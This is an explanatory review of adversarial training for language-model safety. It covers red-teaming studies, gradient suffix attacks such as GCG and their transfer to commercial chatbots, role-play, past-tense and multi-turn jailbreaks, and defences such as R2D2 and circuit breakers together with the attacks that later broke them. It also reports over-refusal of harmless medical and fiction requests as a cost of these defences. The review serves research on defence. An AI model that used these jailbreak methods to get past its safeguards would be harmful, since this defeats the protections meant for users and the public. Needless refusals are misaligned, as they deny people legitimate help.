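# Adversarial training for language model safety: red teaming, jailbreaks and robust refusal

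## Refusal, jailbreaks and the first red-teaming studies

Adversarial training means attacking a model, collecting the inputs that make it misbehave, and training it to respond properly to them. Researchers first developed the idea for image classifiers, where a change too small for the eye to notice can fool the model. For language models, the misbehaviour is usually complying with a harmful request.

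Training a large language model on text scraped from the web does not mark any requests as off limits, so developers add limits afterwards by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It often uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of replies, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is trained to earn high scores from the preference model. Refusal training remains the most common safety method according to *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards more constructive answers, which also cites evidence that the refusals it produces are shallow and brittle. OpenAI has moved away from a strict choice between complying and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward, introduced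 with GPT-5, that penalises unsafe output according to its severity and gives credit for partial or indirect help.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Red teaming is the practice of looking for such failures on purpose, before others find them. Its usual yardstick is the attack success rate (ASR). The tester applies an attack to each of n harmful requests, and a judge J (a person, a list of refusal phrases or another model) marks each reply Rᵢ as 1 for harmful compliance or 0 for anything else:

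ASR = (1/n) Σᵢ J(Rᵢ)

In adversarial training, the developer trains the model on the correct response to each attack that succeeded, then attacks it again. The training data also includes harmless requests so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and asked them to get an AI assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The workers chose their own topics and did not know which model they were talking to. At every turn the interface showed two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per turn to get a harmful reply and gave Anthropic a labelled pair of replies. After each conversation the worker rated their own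 success from 0 to 4.

Pairs from attacks on one model, an assistant with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), became training data for a preference model that scores replies for harmlessness. Anthropic used it as a second measure of success, taking the lowest-scoring reply in each conversation. It also used it to build two of the four kinds of assistant under test:

- a plain language model, with one sample conversation in its prompt so that it would answer as an assistant;
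- a prompted model, with fourteen sample conversations showing helpful, honest and harmless behaviour;
- rejection sampling, where the prompted model drafts sixteen replies and the worker sees only the two that the preference model rates least harmful;
- RLHF, where the prompted model trains to maximise the preference model's score.

Each came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The workers made 38,961 attacks and rated about 35% of them successful.

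The RLHF models became harder to break as they got larger when measured by the harmlessness score, while the other three kinds showed no trend. On the workers' own ratings, no kind of model showed a clear trend with size. This disagreement weakens the main result because the RLHF models were trained to maximise the harmlessness score, a point Ganguli and colleagues make in a footnote. Some of the gain may be real and some may come from the models learning to score well, and the study's design cannot separate the two.

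Models with rejection sampling were the hardest to break overall, though RLHF models were equally hard to break at 52 billion parameters. The researchers had the impression that rejection sampling worked largely by making the model evasive. The model prompted with fourteen example conversations was no harder to break than the plain one. This surprised the researchers, because the same conversations had been very effective at reducing toxic output in their earlier tests with a fixed list of prompts. They suggested that a fixed list is less adversarial than a person who is trying to break the model.

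The study has other limitations. Three reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 attacks, and agreement between them and the original attacker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it only to 0.49. About 50 people produced about 80% of the attacks, and a few workers filled in one template repeatedly because Mechanical Turk paid by the task. Nobody tried to make the models write malicious code, although their training data included Python. When a worker asked for bomb-making instructions, the researchers could not know whether that worker was able to judge if the answer would work.

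Anthropic released the dataset after filtering out possible personal information, and accepted the risk that the conversations could help someone train a more harmful model. The crowdwork alone cost at least $60,000, more than most academic groups could have spent.

The project already included, in substance, a round of adversarial training, since attacks produced the preference data used to train the RLHF models. But those attacks were made against the prompted model, so the RLHF models learned from another model's failures.

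### A language model as the attacker

Paying people to write attacks is slow as well as expensive. Earlier in 2022, a DeepMind team had used a language model to write them instead, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). In a repeated loop, an attacker model writes a question, the target model replies, and a classifier estimates how likely it is that the reply is offensive. This is a black-box method because it needs only the target's outputs, while white-box methods also use the target's weights and gradients.

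The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. It was prompted to be polite but had no refusal training. Gopher was also used as the attacker. The classifier was a much smaller version of Gopher, fine-tuned on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, an older collection of conversations in which paid people tried to provoke chatbots.

Perez and colleagues compared four ways of producing questions. Zero-shot generation gives the attacker the heading of a list of questions and samples whatever follows. Few-shot generation adds five earlier questions as examples, favouring those that drew offensive replies. A question whose reply scored r on the classifier is chosen with probability proportional to e^(r/0.1), so a reply score of 0.9 makes a question about 3,000 times more likely to be chosen than a score of 0.1. Supervised learning fine-tunes the attacker on the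 questions that drew offensive replies. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker according to how offensive the replies are.

The chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of half a million zero-shot questions, or 18,444 in all. Ordinary small talk was enough to elicit such replies, and few of the questions were provocative in themselves. In the sample that the team compared across methods, the classifier judged only 2.3% of the zero-shot questions offensive, against 36% of the questions people had written for the older dataset.

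Reinforcement learning pushed the rate above 40%, but 78% of the successful questions contained the word "invisible". They were variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, and its replies to these were reliably unpleasant.

A tester wants questions that are difficult, meaning that they often cause a failure, and diverse, meaning that they reach many kinds of failure. Maximising reward delivers difficulty at the expense of diversity, because if one question scores best, the best policy is to keep asking it. The DeepMind team therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the attacker's starting behaviour, measured as the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities of the next word. The training loss was

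α × (KL penalty) + (1 − α) × (reinforcement-learning loss)

with α between 0.3 and 0.4. The invisible questions came from α = 0.3. At α = 0.4 the questions were about as difficult and as varied as the human-written ones. Zero-shot questions remained the most varied and the least difficult, and no method came out ahead on both counts.

A model trained on the 40% set would mostly learn about invisibility, while the zero-shot set would give it a much wider range of cases but few of the hard ones that a determined attacker would use.

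Automated and human attackers also found different things. Of the 100 phrases most closely tied to offensive replies, 37 never occurred in the human-written dataset. Variants of the loop found other kinds of failure. The model repeated at least thirteen consecutive words of training data in 1,709 replies, and it gave phone numbers, some of them real, in 3,206 of 100,000 replies to questions meant to elicit them. Offensive replies became more frequent as conversations went on, and one made the next more likely, which a test of single questions would have missed.

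All these counts depend on the classifier. A hate speech classifier will miss misinformation, and Perez and colleagues warn that classifiers are often inaccurate or biased. Their attacker also left gaps in coverage, since a model that rarely writes about a subject will rarely test it. They did not retrain the chatbot on what they found, but they proposed training the attacker and the target together so that each improves against the other, which is adversarial training in its full form.

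### Attacks by gradient

Both of the 2022 projects looked for failures using prompts in fluent English. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, dropped the fluency requirement and attacked models that had been trained to refuse. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string of about twenty tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) to the end of a harmful request, and the string usually looks like gibberish.

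GCG does not aim at any particular harmful answer. It looks for the suffix that makes the model most likely to open its reply by agreeing. Write xᵢ for a harmful request, tᵢ for a compliant opening to it and s for the suffix. The loss is then

L(s) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | xᵢ, s)

and the attack searches for the s that makes it smallest. The opening is a sensible target because a model writes one token at a time, each conditioned on everything before it, and a reply that has begun by complying tends to continue that way.

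Finding s is awkward because text is discrete. An attacker can change a pixel slightly, but can only swap a token for a different one. With twenty positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as in Meta's Llama 2, there are 640,000 possible single swaps, and testing each one requires running the model. Gradients reduce the number of swaps that need testing. Inside the model, every token becomes a list of numbers, and the loss varies smoothly with those numbers, so a single backward pass can estimate whether each possible swap would raise or lower the loss. The estimate is rough because a gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, while a swap changes the numbers by much more. GCG therefore uses the estimates only to shortlist swaps, then measures the real loss of candidates from that list.

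Zou and colleagues describe GCG as a minor adjustment of an older method, AutoPrompt, but the adjustment made a large difference against a well-defended model. They tested for universality, meaning that one suffix works on many requests, by optimising a suffix on 25 harmful requests and trying it on 100 new ones. On Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safeguards, GCG and AutoPrompt both succeeded 98% of the time. On the better-defended Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded 84% of the time and AutoPrompt 35%.

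A transferable suffix works on models other than those used to find it. Transferability was the alarming part of the paper because companies that kept their weights secret had some reason to think they were safe from white-box attacks. The team optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of open models, then added them to 388 harmful requests and sent these to commercial chatbots. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

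| Model | Request alone | One suffix | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The high figure for GPT-3.5 probably overstates the attack's strength. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies, which made it partly a copy of ChatGPT, and attacks are known to transfer easily between a model and its copies. Claude 2 may have been less robust than its low figure suggests, because its chat interface seemed to screen prompts before they reached the model. When the automated suffix failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to thirty seconds rewording each request and got nearly all of them through.

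The last column of the table is higher than the one before it because the attacker had more tries. Differences like this can make comparisons of success rates across papers misleading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a later comparison on a larger Llama 2 model, in which GCG scored 31% and a rival method 89%. GCG was scored on one reply per request, while the rival was scored on the best of 392. If a request works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The rival may still be the better attack, but the two scores can't establish that because the methods had different numbers of tries.

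The choice of judge also affects the measured attack success rate. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight common judges the same 520 replies from Llama 3 under a simplified version of the GCG attack. The judges' success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, compared with 5.0% from a human reader's labels. The judge with the highest rate had counted refusals as successful attacks, apparently because they mentioned bombs. Of 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

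GCG is no longer the most serious threat. It takes a lot of computation, with 500 rounds of 512 queries for one short suffix, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) notes that the latest models resist such suffixes better, while multi-turn human attacks still succeed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) call current gradient attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly: reinforcement learning, evolutionary search, and human attackers, who did better than automated search in their tests. Even so, their gradient attack had a 96% success rate against one defence that relied on an optimised safety prompt, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning.

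Researchers have also used GCG to defend models. Zou and colleagues ended by asking whether models could be fine-tuned to withstand such attacks without losing their abilities. R2D2, a training method from 2024, was designed to do this by generating GCG suffixes while the model trains.

### What an attack can prove

A single harmful reply proves that a failure exists, without a success rate or an agreed benchmark. Chouldechova and colleagues are highly critical of most uses of attack success rate (ASR), but they accept red teaming as an "existence proof" of this kind. A harmful reply can also suggest a fix. The DeepMind team traced one of Gopher's offensive jokes to 546 copies in the training data, which a developer could delete.

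A lack of failures in red-teaming data does not show that a model is safe. While crowdworkers were attacking Anthropic's RLHF model, the company's own staff discovered informally that it would turn abusive if asked to play a malevolent character. The researchers report that none of the 38,961 attacks in their released dataset used this kind of role-play, which later became one of the best-known kinds of jailbreak.

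More tests of the same sort would not have closed the gap. If all half a million of DeepMind's zero-shot questions had drawn harmless replies, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would have been about six in a million, but only for questions from the same generator. Real attackers get their questions elsewhere. Training the generator with reinforcement learning raised the failure rate from 3.7% to over 40% with the same chatbot, so the rate depends on the questions as well as the chatbot. Perez and colleagues also point out that an attacker needs only one attack to succeed, while the defender has to stop them all.

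When a defence passes a test, the strength of that evidence depends roughly on how hard the testers tried to break the defence. Nasr and colleagues write that an empirical test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and that testers should try as hard as they can to break it.

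## Experiments that train models to resist attack

The DeepMind team behind *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* proposed training an attacker and its target against each other, but did not try it. Researchers write the idea as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over a in A of L(θ; a(x), y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a harmful request, y is the response the developer wants (normally a refusal), and a(x) is the request after attack a has altered it. The loss L is high when the model is unlikely to give y. The inner part searches the set A for the attack that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The search then starts again, because a different attack may now raise the loss most.

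The quality of the inner search limits how well this training works. The training does not directly address attacks outside A, and if the search finds only a mediocre attack, the developer minimises the wrong loss.

A few gradient steps on the pixels will usually find a strong attack on an image classifier, so the search takes little compute. For language models, the compute required was the main obstacle. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) puts the time for one GCG attack on a 7-billion-parameter model at 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU. At that rate, a modest run of 500 updates with 8 fresh attacks in each needs 4,000 attacks, or about 1,333 GPU-hours. One earlier group avoided this computation by training on a fixed set of harmful prompts, and reported negative results.

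### HarmBench

HarmBench is primarily a benchmark. Mazeika and colleagues built it because papers on automated attacks used at least nine different evaluation set-ups, which made their success rates impossible to compare. Changing only the length at which the model's reply is cut off could change the attack success rate by up to 30%, so the benchmark fixes that limit at 512 tokens.

The benchmark contains 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which include an image. Another 100 come with a passage of context that makes the request specific. One of the researchers searched Google for answers to 20 of these requests and found none, but found answers to half of a sample from AdvBench, an older collection. The judge, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, counts a reply as a success if the tested model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if the resulting code would not run, so as to separate the model's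 willingness from its competence.

The team ran 18 attacks against 33 models. No attack worked well against every model, and all the models were vulnerable to at least one attack. Within six families of models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, they found no correlation between size and robustness. The exception was requests for copyrighted text, where attacks succeeded more often against the largest models, probably because smaller ones could not recite the text. Differences between families were large, which suggests that training data and methods matter much more than size.

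Ganguli and colleagues found in 2022 that RLHF models became harder to break as they grew, but only when measured by the preference model's scores, so HarmBench contradicts the weaker half of the earlier evidence. The attackers also differed, since Ganguli and colleagues used people and HarmBench used mostly programs. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) also reports that size does not predict robustness, based on seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Those models came from five developers, which makes the effect of size hard to separate from that of training, and their ranking changed with the measure of success.

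### R2D2

Mazeika and colleagues used the same paper to introduce Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which makes the inner search affordable by never finishing it. The method keeps a pool of 180 attacks throughout training, each paired with the compliant opening it is meant to produce. An update goes as follows:

1. Draw 8 attacks at random from the pool.
2. Improve each one with 5 steps of GCG against the model's current weights.
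3. Compute the losses on the improved attacks and update the weights.
4. After every 50 updates, reset 20% of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

The loss has three parts. Write x for an attack, t for its compliant opening and r for a fixed refusal:

L_away = −log(1 − p(t | x))

L_toward = −log p(r | x)

L_total = L_away + L_toward + L_SFT

The away loss lowers the probability that the model complies. If the model gives the compliant opening a probability of 0.9, this loss is 2.3. At a probability of 0.01 the loss is only 0.01, so it has almost no effect once an attack stops working. The toward loss trains the model on what to say instead. The last term is ordinary fine-tuning on UltraChat, a set of harmless conversations, which keeps the model useful.

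The run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours, about a tenth of the compute needed for fresh attacks. It uses less compute because it searches less for each attack. Over 500 updates, each attack is selected about 22 times and gets about 111 GCG steps in total, or fewer if it is reset, while a standard GCG attack runs for 500 steps. The model also keeps changing while each attack is being optimized against it.

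GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against a model trained with R2D2 from the base version of Mistral 7B, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, which had been among the most robust open models. The R2D2 model also resisted every attack in the benchmark better than Zephyr 7B, which was built from the same base with similar code. The gains were smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request based on the target's replies. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers may need to train on several kinds of attack.

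The R2D2 paper describes general performance as preserved. On MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversational ability, the R2D2 model scored 6.0, against 6.5 for Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. The paper on the next defence gives that same Mistral model 7.6, which would raise the loss from 0.5 to 1.6 points.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) dropped the inner search in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Many different prompts can lead a model to the same harmful answer, but they reasoned that the model's internal state while writing that answer should be much the same each time. A defence that disrupts that state would therefore not need to anticipate the prompt.

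The method needs two datasets. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests with harmful answers, which the team generated with an uncensored model. The retain set contains material on which the model's behavior should not change: UltraChat conversations, harmless questions that sound dangerous and, for Llama 3, examples of proper refusals. A well-trained model will refuse a harmful request before it reaches the state the method targets, so the researchers deleted some of the requests and kept the answers.

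Training compares the internal representations of a frozen original model with those of the copy under training. For harmful text x_s and retained text x_r,

L_reroute = max(0, cos(rep_orig(x_s), rep_new(x_s)))

L_retain = ‖rep_orig(x_r) − rep_new(x_r)‖

The cosine of two representations is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The rerouting loss turns the new representation away from the old one and, because it is cut off at zero, stops once the two are perpendicular. The retain loss keeps everything else in place. At step t of T, the rerouting loss has weight α(1 − t/2T) and the retain loss has weight αt/2T. For Mistral, α = 5, so the rerouting weight falls from 5 to 2.5 while the retain weight rises from almost 0 to 2.5.

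The training does not teach the model what to say when a circuit breaker activates, and the output can turn into gibberish. Training took 150 steps, or 20 minutes on a single A100.

Zou and colleagues tested their method on Mistral 7B Instruct alongside the released R2D2 model. The table gives percentage attack success rates for seven of their ten tests and the average over all ten.

| Attack | Refusal training | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
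|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| Translation into other languages | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| TAP (a branching relative of PAIR), transferred | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
| Attacker alters the input embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 |

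R2D2 kept its lead on GCG, the attack it had trained on, and on translated requests, but against PAIR it was barely better than the undefended model. Circuit breakers did well against almost every attack and lowered the MT-Bench score only slightly, from 7.60 to 7.53. On 500 harmless requests from real users, they raised the refusal rate from 2.0% to 3.4%, while R2D2 refused 10.6%.

This is not a clean comparison of the two methods. Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2 from Mistral's base model, whereas circuit breakers were applied to Mistral's instruction-tuned model, so some of the gap in usefulness comes from Mistral's own training. The "refusal-trained" baseline was also weak, since it complied with more than half of the harmful requests even without an attack. Llama 3 8B was a harder test. Circuit breakers reduced its average from 38.1% to 3.8%, but refusals of harmless requests nearly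 tripled, from 2.2% to 6.2%.

Zou and colleagues call the attacks unseen, and the model did not train on them, but they chose the method's settings using attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set. In their ablation, which trained on one category of harm and tested on others, protection depended on how similar the categories were, and training on a narrow category such as cybercrime carried over less well than training on a broad one. Developers therefore still have to list the harms they want to prevent, even though they no longer have to list the attacks. Stronger attackers later defeated both circuit breakers and R2D2.

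### Attacks inside the model

Another way to reduce the cost is to keep the inner search but move it to where gradients work well. Latent adversarial training leaves the prompt alone and adds a disturbance δ to the model's hidden state h:

min over θ, max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ L(h + δ, y) − L(h + δ, ỹ) ]

where y is a harmless completion and ỹ a harmful one. The attacker picks the δ that makes the harmless completion least likely relative to the harmful one, and training pushes the weights the other way. The limit ε matters because a large enough disturbance could make any model produce anything. In a typical set-up, which *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes, the search takes 16 gradient steps. Continuous adversarial training usually means the version that disturbs only the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for the input tokens.

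Users can't enter perturbed embeddings, so it isn't obvious why training on them should help against real prompts. Fu and Wang (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They prove an upper limit on the error of a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems while its input is under attack. The limit falls as the training radius ε grows, but it includes a constant term that remains at any radius. A linear model doing regression is also very different from a chatbot deciding whether to refuse a request.

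Fu and Wang's experiments provide more direct evidence. They trained six models on perturbed embeddings alone, in under 17 minutes each, then attacked them with real prompts. PAIR's success rate fell from 21–64% to 4–15%, depending on the model. But the models became much less useful. Mistral 7B's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 91% of the time before training and 16% after. Qwen2.5 7B's win rate fell less, from 91% to 77%. Fu and Wang's own refinement, which evens out the singular values of the embedding matrix, raised the win rate on two of the six models and lowered it on four. They did not measure over-refusal, so the figures do not show how much of the loss came from needless refusals.

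Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that earlier latent methods trained models against too narrow a range of failures. Those methods find one disturbance at a time, usually one that makes the model give a predetermined harmful answer, while real jailbreaks elicit many kinds of output, including role-play, code and other languages. Chen and colleagues instead learn hundreds of disturbances together. They record the average shift that each one causes deeper in the model, use these shifts as the columns of a matrix, and maximise the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values.

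Rewarding a high nuclear norm favours shifts that are large and different from each other. For example, two perpendicular shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 2, while two identical shifts of that length have a nuclear norm of about 1.41. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under every disturbance and to stay close to its original behaviour on harmless requests.

The team scored seven attacks with StrongREJECT, which gives a refusal zero and rates any other reply by how convincing and specific it is. On Qwen2.5 7B, the score for GCG fell from 49.9 to 1.3 out of 100. The score for CodeChameleon, an attack that hides requests in code, fell from 23.3 to 6.3, while four earlier latent methods had lowered it only to about 19 to 20. In an ablation, the 64 least similar of 512 disturbances protected the model as well as all 512 did, which supports the claim that variety matters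 more than number.

Over-refusal still rose on all three models. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, Qwen's refusal rate rose from 5.6% to 12.5% and Llama 3's from 10.0% to 19.5%. The earlier methods produced higher refusal rates on both models, up to 38.4% on Llama 3. The true increases may be larger, because the training data included 1,000 other prompts from OR-Bench.

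Latent training can also need a lot of data. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that it usually takes more than 150,000 samples, and that training on personality traits, with no examples of harm, gives comparable robustness with a thousandth as many.

### An attacker that learns its own methods

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) returned to attacks in plain language, with a setup similar to the one DeepMind had proposed. An attacker model with 14 billion parameters rewrites harmful requests, and a Llama 3.1 8B defender learns to refuse the rewrites that worked. The attacker gets no examples of jailbreaks and has to discover its methods through reinforcement learning.

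Its reward is the product of two scores between 0 and 1:

R = S_bypass × I_intent

An attack's overall score is the product of two scores. The first is zero for a refusal and otherwise measures how specific and convincing the reply is. The second measures whether the reply still serves the original request. Multiplying them gives an attacker zero for asking something harmless and getting a full answer, whereas averaging them would have given 0.5.

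The defender is trained in two stages because reinforcement learning alone is not enough. It works by comparing several replies to the same prompt, so the model learns nothing when it complies every time. After the first stage, the defender refused 48% of the successful rewrites. The researchers then sampled many replies, kept the best refusals and fine-tuned the model on them, along with harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

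They tested the result on five attacks that were not used in training. The mean StrongREJECT score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272. After three cycles of attack and defence, it had fallen by 76.0%. Of the four attacks written in English, PAIR's score fell least, by 20% to 28% in the first cycle, probably because PAIR adapts to each refusal. Translated requests, which had scored low from the start, scored 13% lower on one test set and slightly higher on the other.

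A control experiment makes this study some of the better evidence that the choice of training attacks matters. Markasserithodi and colleagues repeated the procedure with ready-made PAIR prompts in place of their attacker's rewrites. The new defender cut PAIR's score by 72% to 87% but hardly improved against PAP, which relies on persuasion. The defender's mean reduction was 28.6%. R2D2, which was trained against GCG, had shown the same pattern.

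The defender refused none of 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, though it had trained on others from the same source. On XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound unsafe, it answered only 44.4% of the questions overall and 8% of those set in games or fiction. Its MT-Bench score dropped from 7.42 to 5.50. Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that the defence involves this trade-off because most jailbreaks use fictional framings. A novelist would still find the model close to useless. These results are from the first cycle, whereas the 76% figure is from the third.

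### Consistency training

If a model refuses a harmful request when asked directly, the same refusal is the right response to a jailbroken version of that request. Consistency training therefore trains the model to respond to both in the same way. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares two forms. One fine-tunes the model to give its reply to the clean prompt, y, in response to each altered prompt x, with the loss −Σ log p(y | x). The other trains the model's internal activations on the altered prompt to match those on the clean prompt. Training on replies gave the stronger defence against jailbreaks, while training on activations had almost no effect on refusals of harmless requests.

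In both forms the target is fixed in advance. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the model write its own reply to the jailbreak at every step. A frozen copy, the teacher, sees only the direct request and scores the reply token by token:

δₜ = log p_student(yₜ | jailbreak) − log p_teacher(yₜ | direct request)

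with both probabilities also conditioned on the reply so far. Suppose the student opens with "Sure" at a probability of 0.8, where the teacher would have given it 0.01. The penalty is log 80, or about 4.4, and training makes that opening less likely. The student gets corrected on the mistakes it currently makes.

Han and colleagues also used a tougher test than most. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model, and gave it 40 tries at each of 83 held-out behaviours. It succeeded on 94% to 100% of them against the undefended models. Against the older reply-based training, it succeeded on 16.9% for Qwen3 4B, 12.0% for Qwen3 8B and none for gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's small open model. Against the new method, the figures were 0%, 1.2% and 0%. The style of attack was familiar, though, because the attacker worked from examples of the same PAIR role-play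 prompts that the defended models had trained on.

The "minimal" capability loss in the title holds for only some models. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 90.6% to 88.4% on gpt-oss-20b, but from 80.8% to 59.2% on Qwen3 8B. The older method defended gpt-oss-20b perfectly but reduced its accuracy to 6.8%, leaving the model largely incapable. Han and colleagues say that this model also refused harmless requests significantly more often than the one trained with the newer method, but they don't give a rate for either.

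Consistency training also depends on the model already behaving well. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites evidence that this training can make existing misalignment worse. Mistral 7B Instruct, for example, complied with 57.8% of plain harmful requests in the circuit-breaker tests, so its own responses would be poor training targets.

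## Why trained defences fail under stronger attacks

Zou and colleagues reported that attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded only 3.8% of the time after they added circuit breakers. For Mistral 7B, they reported a 15.7% success rate for an attack that could change the input embeddings without limit. Such an attack should be able to produce almost any output, so the low rate suggests a weak search rather than a robust model. A better search of the same kind later succeeded 100% of the time.

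Embedding attacks need white-box access, which includes access to the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open model such as Llama or Mistral. For a closed model, only the developer's staff, trusted testers and anyone who steals the weights have that access. The 100% figure is therefore a serious concern for open models, but it is not evidence that someone typing into a chat window could get the same result.

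### Re-tests with text alone

Attacks that use only text took longer to succeed. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* introduced IRIS, which searches for prompts that suppress a model's internal refusal feature. IRIS succeeded against circuit breakers 25% of the time, compared with 2.5% for GCG with full access to the weights. Nasr and colleagues then reached 100% attack success on HarmBench, using an attacker model trained with reinforcement learning.

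Circuit breakers were one of 12 defences in that study. Many of the others target prompt injection, in which text that a model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email, contains instructions from somebody else. Against most of the 12, the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. They succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, compared with 2% for a benchmark's fixed attacks. Knowing the design of MELON, a defence that runs the model twice and compares its actions, raised the attacker's success rate from 76% to 95%. We can't use these rates to rank the defences, because the team used different benchmarks and picked whichever attack seemed most promising for each defence.

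The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario. On a selected subset, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and people succeeded in all of them, although this compares the pooled efforts of many people with one search program.

For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired professional red teamers to attack defended versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat interface. Up to three people tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, and each person had 30 minutes per request. An attack counted as successful only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both classified it as a success. The table gives success rates as percentages. In the automated column, a request counts as a success if any of six automated attacks worked on it.

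| Defence | Six automated attacks | People |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3 | 51.7 |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0 | 75.4 |
| DERTA (trains refusal later in the reply too) | 68.3 | 87.9 |

About 92% of the successful conversations took more than one turn, while the automated attacks used a single turn and default settings. Some of the gap comes from the extra turns, and Li and colleagues warn against taking it as proof that people are better attackers. Their result for Cygnet, a closed model that also uses circuit breakers, is harder to discount. Cygnet had looked safer than the open version because Zou and colleagues reported a 0% success rate for automated text attacks on it, but people broke it more often than the open version, at a rate of 70.4%.

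Circuit breakers also reduced usefulness more than the first tests had suggested. Some of the red teamers complained that ordinary medical questions could set off the gibberish. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a short re-test from 2024, found that refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts rose from 4% to 38.5%. Zou and colleagues had measured a rise from 2.2% to 6.2% on real users' requests. OR-Bench prompts resemble harmful ones, so a higher rate is expected, but people with legitimate questions about medicine or security ask similar things.

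### Does optimising attacks during training help?

Nasr and colleagues attribute these failures to training on fixed or weak attacks, which they say does not carry over to new ones. They argue that only training that optimises its attacks as the model changes has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack it optimised. The evidence they cite comes from image classifiers. R2D2, which was not among their 12 defences, is a good test of this idea because it kept improving its GCG suffixes throughout training.

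Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) tried a suffix attack other than GCG on R2D2. It succeeded 12% of the time, not far above the roughly 6% that HarmBench had found for GCG on other requests. When they changed the form of the prompt, the success rate rose to 100%.

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) showed that a much simpler attack also worked. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, with up to 20 attempts per request. This raised the success rate against R2D2 from 23% to 98%, as judged by GPT-4. The reworded requests succeeded 27% of the time on Llama 3 8B, which had no training against GCG. The two models have different origins, so the comparison does not show that R2D2's training did harm, but the training clearly did not help much here.

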